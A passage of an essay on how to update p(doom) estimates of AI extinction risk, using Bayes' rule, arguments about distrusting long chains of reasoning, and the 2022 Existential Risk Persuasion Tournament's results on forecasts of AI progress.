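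Bayes' rule also implies that a reader needs to know how easily false arguments convince her before she decides how much to change her mind. Suppose she finds 90% of true arguments convincing. If she also finds 90% of false ones convincing, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a convincing argument shouldn't change her p(doom). If she finds only 30% of false ones convincing, the ratio is 3, and her p(doom) should rise from, say, 5% to about 14%.

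Long arguments make this harder, because small doubts add up. A person who is 90% sure of each of seven steps, given the ones before, should be only 48% sure that they all hold, but it is easy to accept each step and end up certain of the conclusion. Sempere adds that the concepts themselves can fail. For example, a land value tax in theory distorts nobody's decisions because nobody can make more land, and this argument has persuaded many people. In practice, someone has to measure what the land is worth, which may introduce inefficiency. He writes that concepts shift over decades, and he thinks many arguments about AI have a similar weakness because people first developed them for imagined machines quite unlike today's language models.

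But people who ignore arguments keep whatever view they had before, which for many is a number they made up when a pollster asked. They also miss reassuring arguments, such as the claim that engineers will find and fix dangerous faults in time. The differences between old and new machines could make the danger greater or smaller. The commenter who disagreed with Sempere thinks language models make it greater, because their developers have so little control over what goes on inside them.

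Alexander trusts his reasoning on most subjects and applies his policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. By that standard, AI researchers would have more reason to trust their reasoning about AI risk, at least on the technical steps, than he had to trust his about ancient history.

Sempere worries that he has made himself impossible to persuade by argument. His remedy is to try the models himself, listen to people he trusts for other reasons, and watch whose ideas best predict AI progress.

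### How the 2022 tournament's forecasts turned out

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament makes the last of these possible. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes how the participants did. The table shows the probability they had given to the AI progress that happened. The first three rows cover standard tests for language models.

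| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports much the same result from a similar contest that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. In the contest's second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts improved, while superforecasters still expected too little progress. Perhaps the researchers knew enough about the field to learn the right lesson from their errors.

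The experts' advantage did not extend to other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts seem to have expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, but the faster change came only in AI.

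Participants did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. So skill, effort or both made a difference. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This is partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or things that change slowly.

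The correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters therefore included worried and unworried people in much the same proportions as the other participants in the tournament.

### Why this says little about extinction

Near-term results can show which of two groups forecasts better only if the groups' near-term forecasts differ. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They suspect that people look for evidence to confirm their views, and do so more freely when they don't risk being embarrassed by the results soon. But someone who expects the danger to arrive with much more advanced AI would also give ordinary forecasts for 2025 and alarming ones for 2100. We can't tell from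 the accuracy scores which explanation is right.

The AI results are also fewer than they look. If the four were independent, they would favour the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of about

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

which would be strong evidence that the experts understand AI progress better. But all four mostly reflect a single surprise, that language models improved very quickly, so the real factor is probably closer to that of one question, between 2 and 4.

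Forecasting a test score also takes different knowledge from forecasting extinction. The score forecast only requires judging how fast AI will improve. The extinction forecast also depends on what goals AI systems will have, whether people can correct them, how governments will react and how hard it is to kill everyone. Someone could be very good at predicting AI progress and still judge these other questions badly.

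Waiting for the answer wouldn't help much either. If humanity is still here in 2100, that will favour the median superforecaster's forecast of 0.38% over the median AI expert's 3% by a factor of only

0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03

and if it isn't, nobody will be keeping score.

More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Such questions can test the belief that very capable AI is a long way off, which the results so far have already weakened. Someone whose p(doom) is low mainly because of that belief should probably raise it. But the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already expected AI to become very capable. They doubted that it would want to kill everyone or be able to, and a gold medal in mathematics ten years earlier than forecast is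 little evidence on either point.
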